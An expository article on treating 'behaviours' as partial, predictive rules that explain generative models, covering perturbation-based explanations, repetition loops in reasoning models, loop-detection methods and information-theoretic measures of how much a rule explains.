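# Behaviours as partial, predictive explanations of generative models

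## Explaining a black box by predicting it

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other media from an input, usually with some randomness. Chatbots and image generators run on generative models. Developers train these models with an automatic process that adjusts their internal numbers to fit a large body of examples, so nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Interpretability research tries to recover those rules.

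Some researchers look for rules that take an input to a generative model and predict one aspect of its output, such as whether a text will fall into a loop of repeated phrases. They call each rule a behaviour. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer), a 2023 preprint published in a journal in June 2025, introduced this sense of the term. It adapted an account of explanation that *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) had developed for programs that recognise objects in photographs. On that account, explaining a system means giving a rule that predicts its responses. Whether prediction is enough for explanation remains in dispute.

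### Generative models and classifiers

Holtzman and colleagues write a generative model as a function of two things:

$$\mathcal{M}: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{R} \to \mathcal{Y}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs, such as all strings of at most 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), $\mathcal{R}$ is a source of randomness, and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outputs, such as all images 512 pixels square. Users of text models call the input a prompt. A typical language model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same prompt can produce different texts. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). In principle, the output then depends on the prompt alone, but Holtzman and colleagues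 note that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were unstable even on queries that should have been deterministic.

Most early work on explanation dealt with classifiers, which return one label from a fixed set. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that decides on loans. A 22-year-old without a job or a car asks for 10,000, and the program returns "deny". The paper's method produces a rule that fits the case, which is to deny anyone 25 or younger who has no job and requests more than 5,000. It also produces changes that would reverse the decision, such as a clerk's job and a car.

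A rule that predicts a classifier's label predicts its entire output. For a generative model, a readable rule can at best predict some feature of the output, such as whether an image contains a dog. An uncompressed colour image of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 6.3 million bits to store, while a label of "grant" or "deny" takes one, and the next image from the same prompt will be different.

Both kinds of system can be black boxes, meaning systems that an observer studies only through their inputs and outputs. Guidotti and colleagues apply the term both when the observer doesn't know the internals and when the observer knows them but can't interpret them. Publishing the billions of numbers inside a model therefore doesn't by itself stop the model from being a black box.

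Fong and Vedaldi separate two questions about such a system. The first is what it has learned to do, meaning the properties of the map from inputs to outputs. The second is how it does it, meaning the internal mechanisms that give the map those properties. For example, a classifier might give the same answer for a photograph and a rotated copy, which anyone who can feed it photographs can check. Explaining how it does this requires finding the components that make the answer insensitive to rotation, and these could be completely different in two networks with identical answers. In a 2019 tutorial, *Understanding models via visualizations and attribution*, Vedaldi added a third question, how the network learns to do it. Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 paper deals mainly with the first question. Holtzman and colleagues do the same for generative models, arguing that researchers who look for mechanisms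 first need to know which regularities in the output to explain.

### Uncertainty in bits

A prediction is worth something only where there was uncertainty to begin with. Entropy measures that uncertainty: it is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so that rare outcomes carry more than common ones, and entropy is the average of this quantity over all the outcomes:

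$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because each side has probability 0.5 and carries 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32. Its entropy is the average weighted by probability, $0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32$, or about 0.47 bits. Somebody who always calls heads will be right 90% of the time with this coin, so they learn less on average from seeing each flip. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because it always lands heads.

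The same arithmetic applies to features of a model's output. If a prompt about a park yields a picture with a dog half the time, an observer who knows the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about whether a dog will appear. If a prompt about a dog walker yields one 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain. No rule that uses only the prompt can remove this uncertainty, because it comes from random sampling. The best such a rule can do is give the right probability. With a deterministic classifier, the input determines the label, so the only uncertainty is about which input will arrive.

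### Rules that predict

Fong and Vedaldi took the idea of an explanation as a predictor from Ryan Turner, whose 2015 workshop paper dealt with classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. Turner (2016), in *A Model Explanation System*, extended it. His motivating case is a program that raises alerts about credit card fraud. A human analyst has to act on each alert and wants to know why it came up. Turner's explanation is a simple condition on the card's history, such as two purchases in person in the USA followed by $1,700 spent in another country. The condition has to hold for the case in hand, and it earns a score according to how well it separates alerts from non-alerts in general:

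$$S(E) = P(E \mid f = 1) - P(E \mid f = 0)$$

This is the share of alerts for which the condition $E$ holds, minus the share of non-alerts for which it holds. A condition that always holds scores 0. The classifier itself would score 1 as a condition, but it is usually too complicated to be admissible. On a German credit data set, the condition "no checking account" scored 0.491 as an explanation of one model's decisions. So a single readable condition can predict a black box's decisions fairly well, though far from perfectly.

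Fong and Vedaldi keep the core of this and loosen the form. An explanation in their sense is "a rule that predicts the response of a black box" to certain inputs, and the rule need not be a condition for one label. Their first example is close to trivial. Let $f$ be a classifier that returns $+1$ for "robin" and $-1$ for "no robin", and let $\mathcal{X}_c$ be the set of photographs that really show a robin. The rule is

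$$Q_1: \quad x \in \mathcal{X}_c \Leftrightarrow f(x) = +1$$

In words, the classifier returns $+1$ for all robins and for nothing else. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the rule holds only approximately. Fong and Vedaldi measure its faithfulness as its expected prediction error,

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}[1 - \delta_{Q_1}]$$

where $\delta_{Q_1}$ is 1 for a photograph on which the rule holds and 0 for one on which it fails. The result is the share of photographs on which the rule fails, and a low value means a faithful rule.

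The average depends on how often each photograph occurs. For example, a classifier might miss 20% of robins and wrongly report a robin in 1% of other photographs. $Q_1$ then fails on 10.5% of photographs if half of them show robins, but on about 1.2% if only one in a hundred does, even though the rule and the classifier are the same. In the second case, a rule that always predicted $-1$ would fail on only 1.8%, so a low error need not mean much. A claim about faithfulness is therefore incomplete without an input distribution, that is, how often each input occurs.

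$\mathcal{L}_1$ is also the classifier's error rate. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes accuracy, which is agreement with the truth, from fidelity, which is agreement with the black box. $Q_1$ predicts that the black box outputs the true label, so its fidelity equals the classifier's accuracy. A rule that also captured the classifier's mistakes, such as "the classifier returns $+1$ for any small bird with an orange breast", could have higher fidelity and would be more informative. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that $Q_1$ offers little insight to anyone who already knows what the classifier is for.

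Their second example relates two inputs to each other:

$$Q_2: \quad x \sim_{\text{rot}} x' \Rightarrow f(x) = f(x')$$

Rule $Q_2$ is that if $x'$ is a rotated copy of $x$, the classifier gives both the same answer. Its error has to be an average over pairs of photographs that are rotations of each other. Two photographs drawn independently practically never are, and an if-then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so without this restriction every classifier would pass. $Q_2$ predicts the answer for one photograph only when given the answer for the other, so a broken classifier that returned $-1$ for everything would satisfy it perfectly. The two rules capture different properties of the classifier, and neither describes it completely. Both are readable because people already understand robins and rotations.

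Because faithfulness is a prediction error, a computer can search for faithful rules in the way it searches for any good predictor. Fong and Vedaldi's search goes through a large pool of candidate rules and picks the one with the lowest total cost. In simplified notation, the cost of a rule $Q$ is

$$\text{cost}(Q) = \frac{e_1(Q) + \dots + e_n(Q)}{n} + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}(Q)$$

where $e_i(Q)$ is the error of the rule on the $i$-th of $n$ sample inputs. The first term is therefore the rule's average error on the samples. The second is a penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. It has two jobs: to steer the search away from rules that fit only the $n$ samples, and to favour simple rules, which will "hopefully" be easier to interpret.

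A rule can be simple and have low error but still be uninformative. Fong and Vedaldi show this with $Q_3$, a variant of the rotation rule in which the classifier's answer stays the same for rotations up to an angle $\theta$. At $\theta = 0$, the rule is true but useless, because it means only that the classifier gives the same answer for the same photograph. A rule for angles up to 90 degrees is more informative than one for angles up to 10 degrees, because it implies the second rule and also covers larger angles. Fong and Vedaldi therefore set the penalty to $-\theta$, which favours large angles.

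The angle the search returns then depends on $\lambda$. Suppose a rule for 15 degrees fails on 1% of pairs and a rule for 90 degrees fails on 20%. The search returns the first rule if $\lambda$ is 0.001 per degree and the second if it is 0.005. Fong and Vedaldi also acknowledge a logical problem in a footnote. If the answer truly never changed under a rotation of 10 degrees, it would stay the same through 36 such steps, which make a full turn, so invariance to small angles would imply invariance to all angles. They suggest reading the rule as saying that the answer changes slowly, or measuring the angle from an upright position.

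### Which changes to the input count

In $Q_3$, the angle determines which changes to a photograph the rule covers. Fong and Vedaldi make the more general point that an explanation's meaning depends in large part on what varying the input means. They illustrate this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a classification depends on. One way to make such a map is to compute the gradient, which gives how fast the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, $f(x) = \langle w, x \rangle + b$, the gradient is $w$ for every photograph, so the map highlights the same pixels for a robin and for a blank wall. This map correctly describes the effect of arbitrary small changes, but it doesn't show which parts of a particular photograph mattered. If the only permitted change is to fade pixels out, the calculation gives each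 weight multiplied by its pixel's value, so the map depends on the photograph.

For their own experiments they chose deletion. A mask $m$ assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 deletes it, and the search looks for the smallest deletion that makes the score for the object collapse:

$$m^* = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lambda \|\mathbf{1} - m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

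The first term grows with the deleted area, and the second is the score for class $c$ on the altered photograph. A pixel must have some value, so "deleting" it needs a definition. They tried replacing deleted pixels with a constant colour, with random noise and with a blurred copy of the photograph.

The first masks lowered the classifier's score without deleting the object. In a photograph of a cup, the search drew structured swirls along the rim, and GoogLeNet, the classifier under study, no longer recognised the picture. In another photograph, it left a pole standing and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Neural networks respond erratically to some patterns that hardly ever occur in real photographs, and a search for the easiest way to lower a score will find them. These masks were good explanations in the narrow sense that they correctly predicted that the score would fall, but the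 predictions were about pictures that the network would almost never be given in normal use.

Fong and Vedaldi added two constraints. The mask had to work on average while the photograph shifted by a few pixels at random, so that it could not depend on exact detail. It also had to be smooth, so they penalised abrupt changes and built the mask on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells before enlarging it. The resulting masks gave predictions that anyone could test by editing the picture. One mask for the class "chocolate sauce" covered the spoon and not the jar full of sauce, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar. The training photographs for that class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. Fong and Vedaldi also reduced the masks to crude black-and-white shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs with all three kinds of deletion. The scores fell quickly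 with each kind, so the masks probably did not depend on the quirks of any one of them.

Two of the choices behind these results have since drawn criticism, the first from Fong and Vedaldi themselves. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so different penalty weights give different masks with no known way to compare them. Their method instead fixes the area in advance, finds the best mask of that size, and then looks for the smallest size that keeps the score above a chosen level. On a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than keeping all of it.

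The other choice is the method of deletion, which is still unsettled. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) notes that masked and blurred pictures tend to look unlike anything in the training data, and proposes using a generative model to fill the gap with plausible scenery. But in an example from *Inpainting Insights* (2026), the inpainting model LaMa was supposed to replace some rose hips with background and instead reconstructed them from traces at the edge of the gap. Widening the gap by a few pixels fixed this, but it gave the researcher one more number to set.

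All these experiments also had a numerical output to measure, because a classifier gives a score for each class. A generative model that summarises an article returns a paragraph, which has no score to compare before and after a sentence is deleted from the article. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) applies deletion methods to such models by adding a function, called a scalarizer, that turns the output text into a number. The paper tries several scalarizers, since nothing in the model determines which number to use.

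## What counts as a behaviour

The function that turns a text into a number has a counterpart in the definition of Holtzman and colleagues. A behaviour takes the same kind of input as their generative model $\mathcal{M}$ and returns a prediction about one feature of the output:

$$\mathcal{B}: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{F}$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of values that the prediction can take, and whoever proposes the behaviour chooses it. In Holtzman and colleagues' first example, $\mathcal{M}$ is an image generator and $\mathcal{B}$ maps a prompt to the probability that the picture will contain at least one dog, so $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of numbers from 0 to 1. In their second, $\mathcal{M}$ is a language model and $\mathcal{B}$ predicts whether the text will eventually enter a repetition loop, so $\mathcal{F}$ contains only "yes" and "no".

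The randomness $\mathcal{R}$ appears in $\mathcal{M}$ but not in $\mathcal{B}$, so a probability suits the dog example better than a yes-or-no answer.

The formula alone excludes very little. A rule that returns 0.5 for every prompt fits it, and so does one that returns "yes" whenever the prompt has an even number of letters. Holtzman and colleagues add that a behaviour explains a model only to the extent that it carries information about the model's outputs, measured as mutual information.

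### Checking the prediction

To find out whether a prediction about dogs was right, somebody has to look at the picture and decide whether it contains a dog. The definition leaves this step implicit. It amounts to a second function, which reads the observed value of the feature off the output:

$$\phi: \mathcal{Y} \to \mathcal{F}_{\text{obs}}$$

For dogs, $\phi$ could be a person or an object detector that answers yes or no. A researcher can then compare the predicted probabilities with how often the answer is yes. If the detector mistakes wolves for dogs, this comparison will make a correct behaviour look wrong.

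Researchers who study repetition loops use quite different versions of $\phi$. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times. A short program can check this, but it can't tell a loop from legitimate repetition, such as repeated lines in code. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, therefore give the prompt and response to another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, which judges whether the text is stuck and quotes the text where the loop begins. Human reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops it reported, and kept its starting point for 74% to 92% of the confirmed loops.

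The two tests classify some texts differently. De Negri and colleagues require the repetition to continue until the response reaches its limit of 4,096 tokens, so a response that repeats one sentence a hundred times and then stops is a loop by the first test but not by theirs. Both tests might also have trouble detecting what *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) calls a soft loop, in which a model keeps adding entries to a numbered list but many of the entries give the same answer. The number changes with each entry, so a search for identical sequences of 30 tokens can miss the repetition. The measured rate of looping therefore depends on $\phi$ as well as on the model.

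A rule that reads the finished output can also be mistaken for a prediction. One rule that De Negri and colleagues tested flags a response when it reaches the token limit. Under their definition all loops reach the limit, and very few healthy responses do, so the rule gives a randomly chosen looping response a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one more than 99.8% of the time. But it flags the loop only at the last token, when the loop has already filled the response, so the rule would make a decent $\phi$ but is useless as a $\mathcal{B}$.

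### Rules and output patterns

Holtzman and colleagues use the word "behavior" in two senses. They formally define it as "a function from the same input medium to a feature set", but later describe shared behavior as "patterns that are found in both the training and inference data", where the inference data are the model's outputs. It is clearer to keep "behaviour" for the function, which a researcher writes down, and to call a regularity in the texts or images an output pattern, although many papers use "behaviour" for the regularity.

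An output pattern and a behaviour that predicts it can each exist without the other. Suppose a model falls into a loop on 5% of prompts and nobody knows which prompts cause it. The output pattern is real, but the best available behaviour returns 0.05 for every prompt. Or suppose someone proposes that an image generator draws a dog whenever the prompt contains the word "bark". If the generator draws trees instead, the rule is still a behaviour in the formal sense, but it predicts an output pattern that doesn't exist.

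### The example of copying

Holtzman and colleagues use copying, in which a language model reproduces words or phrases from its prompt, as an example throughout their paper. They place copying on a map that runs from benchmarks at the top, through skills and behaviours, to the structures inside the network.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. Someone might notice that Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, score higher than older networks on a benchmark for text generation, especially on summaries. News articles constantly mention people and places that are new to the model, so a good summary has to copy their names. But the score measures only the quality of the summaries, so it can't show whether copying caused the improvement. Scores can even reward mistakes. Holtzman and colleagues cite work by Rohrbach and colleagues on programs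 that captioned photographs and mentioned objects that weren't in them. Standard scoring methods rewarded these errors because they brought the wording closer to the reference captions.

Summarising is a skill, meaning something people want done and can do well or badly. Copying is a behaviour that isn't tied to one skill. It helps with a summary, but a model that copies its input when asked for a paraphrase fails. Holtzman and colleagues therefore suggest combining behaviours with tasks to make new tests. Their example is an imagined model that can hide messages in ordinary text. A tester could ask it to hide the word "pooch" in a limerick, and then in a function that generates Fibonacci numbers, without needing a separate benchmark for hidden messages.

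A mechanism is the computation inside the model that produces the output pattern. Researchers built a copying component into a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one step at a time, to improve its summaries. Transformers have no purpose-built copying component, but they learn to copy anyway. Researchers later found the parts of the network that do the copying, known as copying heads, and this led to the discovery of induction heads, which match more abstract patterns. Other recurrent networks also copy without a purpose-built component. A rule about when copying occurs could therefore hold for several kinds of network with different mechanisms.

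A single striking output is weaker than any of these. If a model copies an unusual surname from one article into its summary, that does not establish what it will do with the next article. A behaviour needs a rule that covers other inputs, such as "a surname that occurs at least three times in an article will appear in the summary, spelled the same way, with probability 0.9". Here $\phi$ is a text search, and anybody could check the rule on a thousand new articles.

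### Metamodels

A metamodel is a simpler model built to predict another model's outputs. Every behaviour is a metamodel that covers one feature of those outputs and ignores the rest. It could be a sentence, a formula or another trained network. For example, *How Much is Left?* (2026) mentions earlier work by Qiu and colleagues, who used a small model to predict the length of a language model's response from the prompt. This fits the definition closely, with $\mathcal{X}$ as the set of prompts, $\mathcal{F}$ as the set of possible lengths, and $\phi$ as the function that counts the tokens in the response. A small network may also be hard to read, so people can't necessarily understand a metamodel.

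Holtzman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalisation. An ordinary model generalises if what it learned from its training examples holds for new data from the same source, whereas a metamodel generalises if predictions that hold in one part of the generative model's range also hold in another. For example, a rule about copied surnames based on news articles may or may not hold for court judgments. Researchers who can't afford to train a large model can still study the second kind, because they only need to run one.

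*How Much is Left?* itself predicts length differently, using a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the network's activations while the model is writing. The probe gives information about the model, but its input is those activations, so it isn't a function from $\mathcal{X}$ to $\mathcal{F}$. A rule that predicts length from the prompt and the text written so far does count as a behaviour, because a language model treats the two as one longer input, which is also a member of $\mathcal{X}$.

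### Four relations to the training data

Holtzman and colleagues also sort output patterns by how they relate to the model's training data. Their names for the four relations all contain the word "behavior", but the names refer to patterns in data rather than rules.

- **Shared:** the pattern occurs both in the training data and in the outputs. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, writes a summary if the prompt ends an article with "TL;DR" (short for "too long; didn't read"), as people do online. Researchers discovered this by looking at what GPT-2 wrote, and only afterwards tested it on benchmarks.
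- **Idiosyncratic:** the pattern occurs in the outputs but doesn't seem to come directly from the training data. Many large models, for instance, produce translations of zero length.
- **Contingent:** one pattern in the training data leads to a different pattern in the outputs. The suggested example is the disputed claim that certain nonsense words have stable meanings for the image generator DALL-E 2.
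- **Unexpressed:** the pattern occurs in the training data but not in the outputs. When Holtzman and colleagues wrote, models could not yet keep a very long story consistent, as human authors do.

Shared patterns are the easiest to look for, because a researcher who finds one in the outputs can search for the same pattern in the training data. With contingent patterns, the researcher doesn't know what to search for. The scheme also mixes description with claims about causes. A pattern may occur in both the training data and the outputs without the first having caused the second, and only an experiment that changes the training data can show whether it did.

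### Repetition loops

Researchers have studied loops for longer than most output patterns. Pipis and colleagues credit *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) with bringing them to wide attention. That paper showed that language models write generic and repetitive text when the generation method strongly favours probable words. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper about models that read scanned documents, recounts that the 2020 paper also illustrated how a phrase becomes more probable each time the model repeats it. Ari Holtzman's doctoral dissertation, *Interpretation Errors* (2023), traces the problem to treating a text's probability as a measure of its correctness.

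Adding randomness makes loops rarer. Operators control the amount with a setting called temperature, where 0 means greedy decoding and higher values make the model take less probable tokens more often.

Loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but they have returned with reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures, and all nine models looped at low temperature. DeepSeek's smallest Qwen-based model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, although QwQ-32B, whose responses it was trained to imitate,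 looped in only 4%.

#### A rule based on difficulty

One of their results comes close to a behaviour in the formal sense. They ranked the problems by how often a model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The other models, except Phi-4-reasoning, showed a similar pattern.

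How much this predicts depends on the choice of $\mathcal{F}$. A yes-or-no rule that the model loops on hard problems and doesn't loop on easy ones would be right for 69% of these responses, but a rule that never predicted a loop would be right for 68%. A rule that gave the probability of a loop as 0.51 for hard problems and 0.13 for easy ones would preserve a large difference that the yes-or-no rule loses.

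Even this version is crude, because it groups different problems together as "hard". Greedy decoding involves no sampling, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from this grouping. The rule is also awkward to use as a forecast, because someone has to run the model on the problems first to find out which ones it finds hard.

Pipis and colleagues propose that loops come from errors in learning. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training texts take a useful next step with probability $1-p$ and go back to the start with probability $p$. Going back is easy to learn. The useful step is hard to learn, and the model can't tell it apart from $n-1$ wrong ones. The best the model can then do is to divide the probability equally:

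$$P(\text{each candidate step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}, \qquad P(\text{going back}) = p$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each candidate has probability 0.14 and going back has probability 0.3, so at temperature 0 the model goes back every time, although the training texts moved forward 70% of the time.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained small Transformers to find a goal at the end of one of five paths, using these same numbers. At temperature 0, the models mostly went back and forth between the start and the fork. The models reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. With shorter paths, the right choice at the fork was easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared. The paper now carries a correction because a programming error affected the first version of these path experiments. Pipis and colleagues retrained the models and report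 that the main conclusions still hold.

The path task supports the proposed mechanism in a simple setting, but the evidence from real reasoning models is weaker. In one example, QwQ-32B took over from OpenThinker3-1.5B just before the point where the smaller model began to loop, and made substantial progress on the problem. This fits the idea that the smaller model had failed to learn the useful step, but it is a single case.

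#### How far the results carry over

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks expected to cause loops. Some are long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of digits, and others are puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of these tasks but on only about 7% of the 2025 AIME problems. A claim about how often a model loops must therefore specify an input distribution, just as a claim about faithfulness must. The commercial models tested, which date from 2025, looped on about 5% to 23% of LoopBench tasks, less often than most of the open models.

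They also separate numerical loops, in which digits recur, from statement loops, in which sentences recur. Numerical loops occurred in all kinds of model, but statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced statement loops on 45% of the tasks, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, produced them on less than 1%. A behaviour that predicts only "a loop" would miss this difference.

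Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. In Duan and colleagues' results, the looping rate of the DeepSeek models built from Qwen fell from 62% to 56% to 50% as the size rose from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. The rate for the Qwen3 models stayed between 27% and 31% across a similar range of sizes. The rule that larger models loop less may therefore predict looping well within some families but poorly across all models, though the two studies also used different tasks and settings.

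#### Where loops come from

Loops don't fit neatly into one of the four relations. Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were and reported that more repetitive training texts led to more repetitive outputs, which suggests a shared pattern. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 models that were already trained. The procedure starts from a random pair of tokens and keeps adding the most probable next token, showing the model only the last two each time. It then records whether the model ends up repeating a single token forever. Pythia-160M did so from 43% of the starting pairs and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%, although the two are similar in size and were trained on the same collection of texts.

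So the training texts and the size of the model don't together determine the result, at least on this measure. But the measure is far from normal use. Vera Zúñiga notes that putting nine tokens before the starting pair can change the result completely, and that comparing finished models can't refute an experiment that altered the training data.

By Pipis and colleagues' account, many loops would be contingent, because the training texts only occasionally return to an earlier step, while the outputs do so endlessly. But when the researchers added looping examples to the training data for the path task, at a rate of one in a thousand, a model that had started to loop became more and more certain to continue. Several of the relations may therefore hold for the same output pattern.

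#### Predicting a loop while the model writes

Duan and colleagues tried to predict statement loops from the model's internal state. Their method raised an alarm before the repetition began in 64% to 76% of loops, depending on the model, and gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. Half of their test cases were loops. If loops were rare, the false alarm rate they call low would make most alarms false. For example, if 5% of responses looped, a detector that caught 74% of loops and gave false alarms on 24% of normal responses would flag 37 loops and 228 normal responses out of 1,000, so about six in seven alarms would be false.

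De Negri and colleagues used a more realistic mix of responses. They used three open models to sample ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, and only a few percent of the responses looped. They then set each method to raise a false alarm on about 5% of healthy responses. The table gives the share of detected loops for which the method's first alarm came before the loop began. The text rule is the best of three that measure how much of the text so far repeats itself. The probe reads the model's internal state without altering the model.

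| Model | Random alarms | Best text rule | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B-Instruct | 25% | 30% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34% | 36% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17% | 20% | 26% |

The probes gave early warning of most loops in two of the three models, but they need access to the model's internals. The text rules would count as behaviours, but they did hardly better than chance. They were simple formulas, though, and none used information about what the prompt asked for. A rule that did, for instance by estimating how hard the problem is, might do better.

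## How much a behaviour explains

Holtzman and colleagues measure how much a behaviour explains by how much uncertainty about the output it removes. Let $Y$ be the model's output for a randomly chosen prompt $X$, and let $B = \mathcal{B}(X)$ be the behaviour's prediction for that prompt. The mutual information between them is

$$I(Y;B) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the output for an observer who doesn't know the prediction. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid B)$ is the average entropy that remains once the observer knows the prediction. The difference is the number of bits the prediction supplies. It is never negative, and is zero if outputs and predictions are independent.

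The calculation is easiest for a single yes-or-no feature. Take an invented model and a rule that flags 20% of prompts as prone to loops. The model loops on 90% of the flagged prompts and 5% of the unflagged ones, so it loops on 22% of all prompts. If $L$ records whether an output loops, its entropy is

$$H(L) = -0.22 \log_2 0.22 - 0.78 \log_2 0.78 \approx 0.760$$

Among flagged prompts the entropy is 0.469 bits, and among unflagged prompts it is 0.286. Weighting each figure by the size of its group gives the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the flag:

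$$H(L \mid B) = 0.2 \times 0.469 + 0.8 \times 0.286 \approx 0.323$$

The rule therefore supplies $0.760 - 0.323 = 0.437$ bits, or 58% of the uncertainty about looping.

Holtzman and colleagues apply their formula to the whole output, which lowers the percentage a great deal. Suppose the outputs have an entropy of 300 bits and the flag gives information only about looping. The rule still supplies 0.437 bits, but this is only about 0.15% of the total, so a rule that predicts loops well predicts very little of the text.

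In practice a flag will usually bear on other things too. The information it carries about the output splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;B) = I(L;B) + I(Y;B \mid L)$$

The last term is the information the flag gives about the rest of the text once we know whether the text loops. If most flagged prompts are mathematics problems, the flag also predicts equations and digits, and this term could be many times larger than 0.437 bits. A rule could then score well on whole outputs while predicting loops badly. Anyone who claims to predict loops should therefore report $I(L;B)$.

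The number of bits also depends on how hard the feature is to guess. Suppose another rule names a surname from an article, and the summary contains that surname with probability 0.9 and otherwise contains no surname. If the surname could be any of a million equally likely ones, the rule supplies about 18 bits, roughly 40 times as many as the loop rule. But a rule that supplies more bits isn't necessarily more useful to someone whose model keeps getting stuck in loops.

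### The ceiling

A behaviour that sees only the prompt can't supply more information about the output than the prompt itself does. Anyone who has the prompt and the rule can work out the prediction, so learning the prediction as well adds nothing. Forgetting the prompt and keeping only the prediction can't reduce the average uncertainty. Together, these two facts give

$$H(Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X, B) \le H(Y \mid B)$$

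and subtracting both ends from $H(Y)$ gives the ceiling:

$$I(Y;B) \le I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on one variable can increase the information it carries about another. The same argument works for a single feature, with $L$ in place of $Y$.

The ceiling is lower than the full entropy because sampling is random. Suppose that in the loop example 16% of prompts always cause a loop, 72% never do, and the remaining 12% do so half the time. These figures are consistent with the rates above if the flag covers all of the 16% and a third of the 12%. Someone who knew how often each prompt causes a loop would be uncertain only about the last group. That uncertainty is 1 bit for 12% of prompts, or 0.120 bits on average, so the ceiling is 0.760 − 0.120 = 0.640 bits. Of the 0.760 bits of uncertainty about looping, the rule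 removes 0.437, a better rule could remove another 0.203, and no rule based on the prompt could remove the remaining 0.120.

A researcher can estimate this ceiling by running the model many times on each prompt and counting the loops. If the rule is far below the ceiling, a better one is worth looking for. If the model is fully deterministic, the ceiling equals the entropy, and any remaining uncertainty is due to the rule.

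### The mechanistic distribution

These figures, like a rule's faithfulness, depend on the input distribution. If the rule flagged only 2% of prompts and the looping rates for flagged and unflagged prompts stayed the same, it would supply 0.065 bits, about a seventh as much as before.

Holtzman and colleagues use the term "mechanistic distribution" for the special case in which every possible input is equally likely. A behaviour's score then measures how well the behaviour predicts the model on arbitrary input, rather than on what people type. Holtzman and colleagues consider this closer to the aim of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the whole network.

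Nearly all of these inputs are long strings of gibberish. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum input length of 2,048 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many strings of 2,048 tokens as of 2,047, so almost every input has the maximum length. A rule that flags difficult mathematics problems would flag almost none of these inputs and so supply almost no information. Holtzman and colleagues expect good behaviours to be hard to find among such inputs because people usually predict outputs from features of human language.

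A high score on the mechanistic distribution also doesn't guarantee a high score on the ordinary test. Text that a person might write makes up such a tiny share of all possible strings that a behaviour could fail on every realistic prompt and still score almost perfectly on the mechanistic distribution.

### The length of a rule

Mutual information does not account for how complicated a rule is. To favour simple rules, Holtzman and colleagues use the principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. The principle is that the shortest description of data provides the best explanation of them (Grünwald and Roos, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019).

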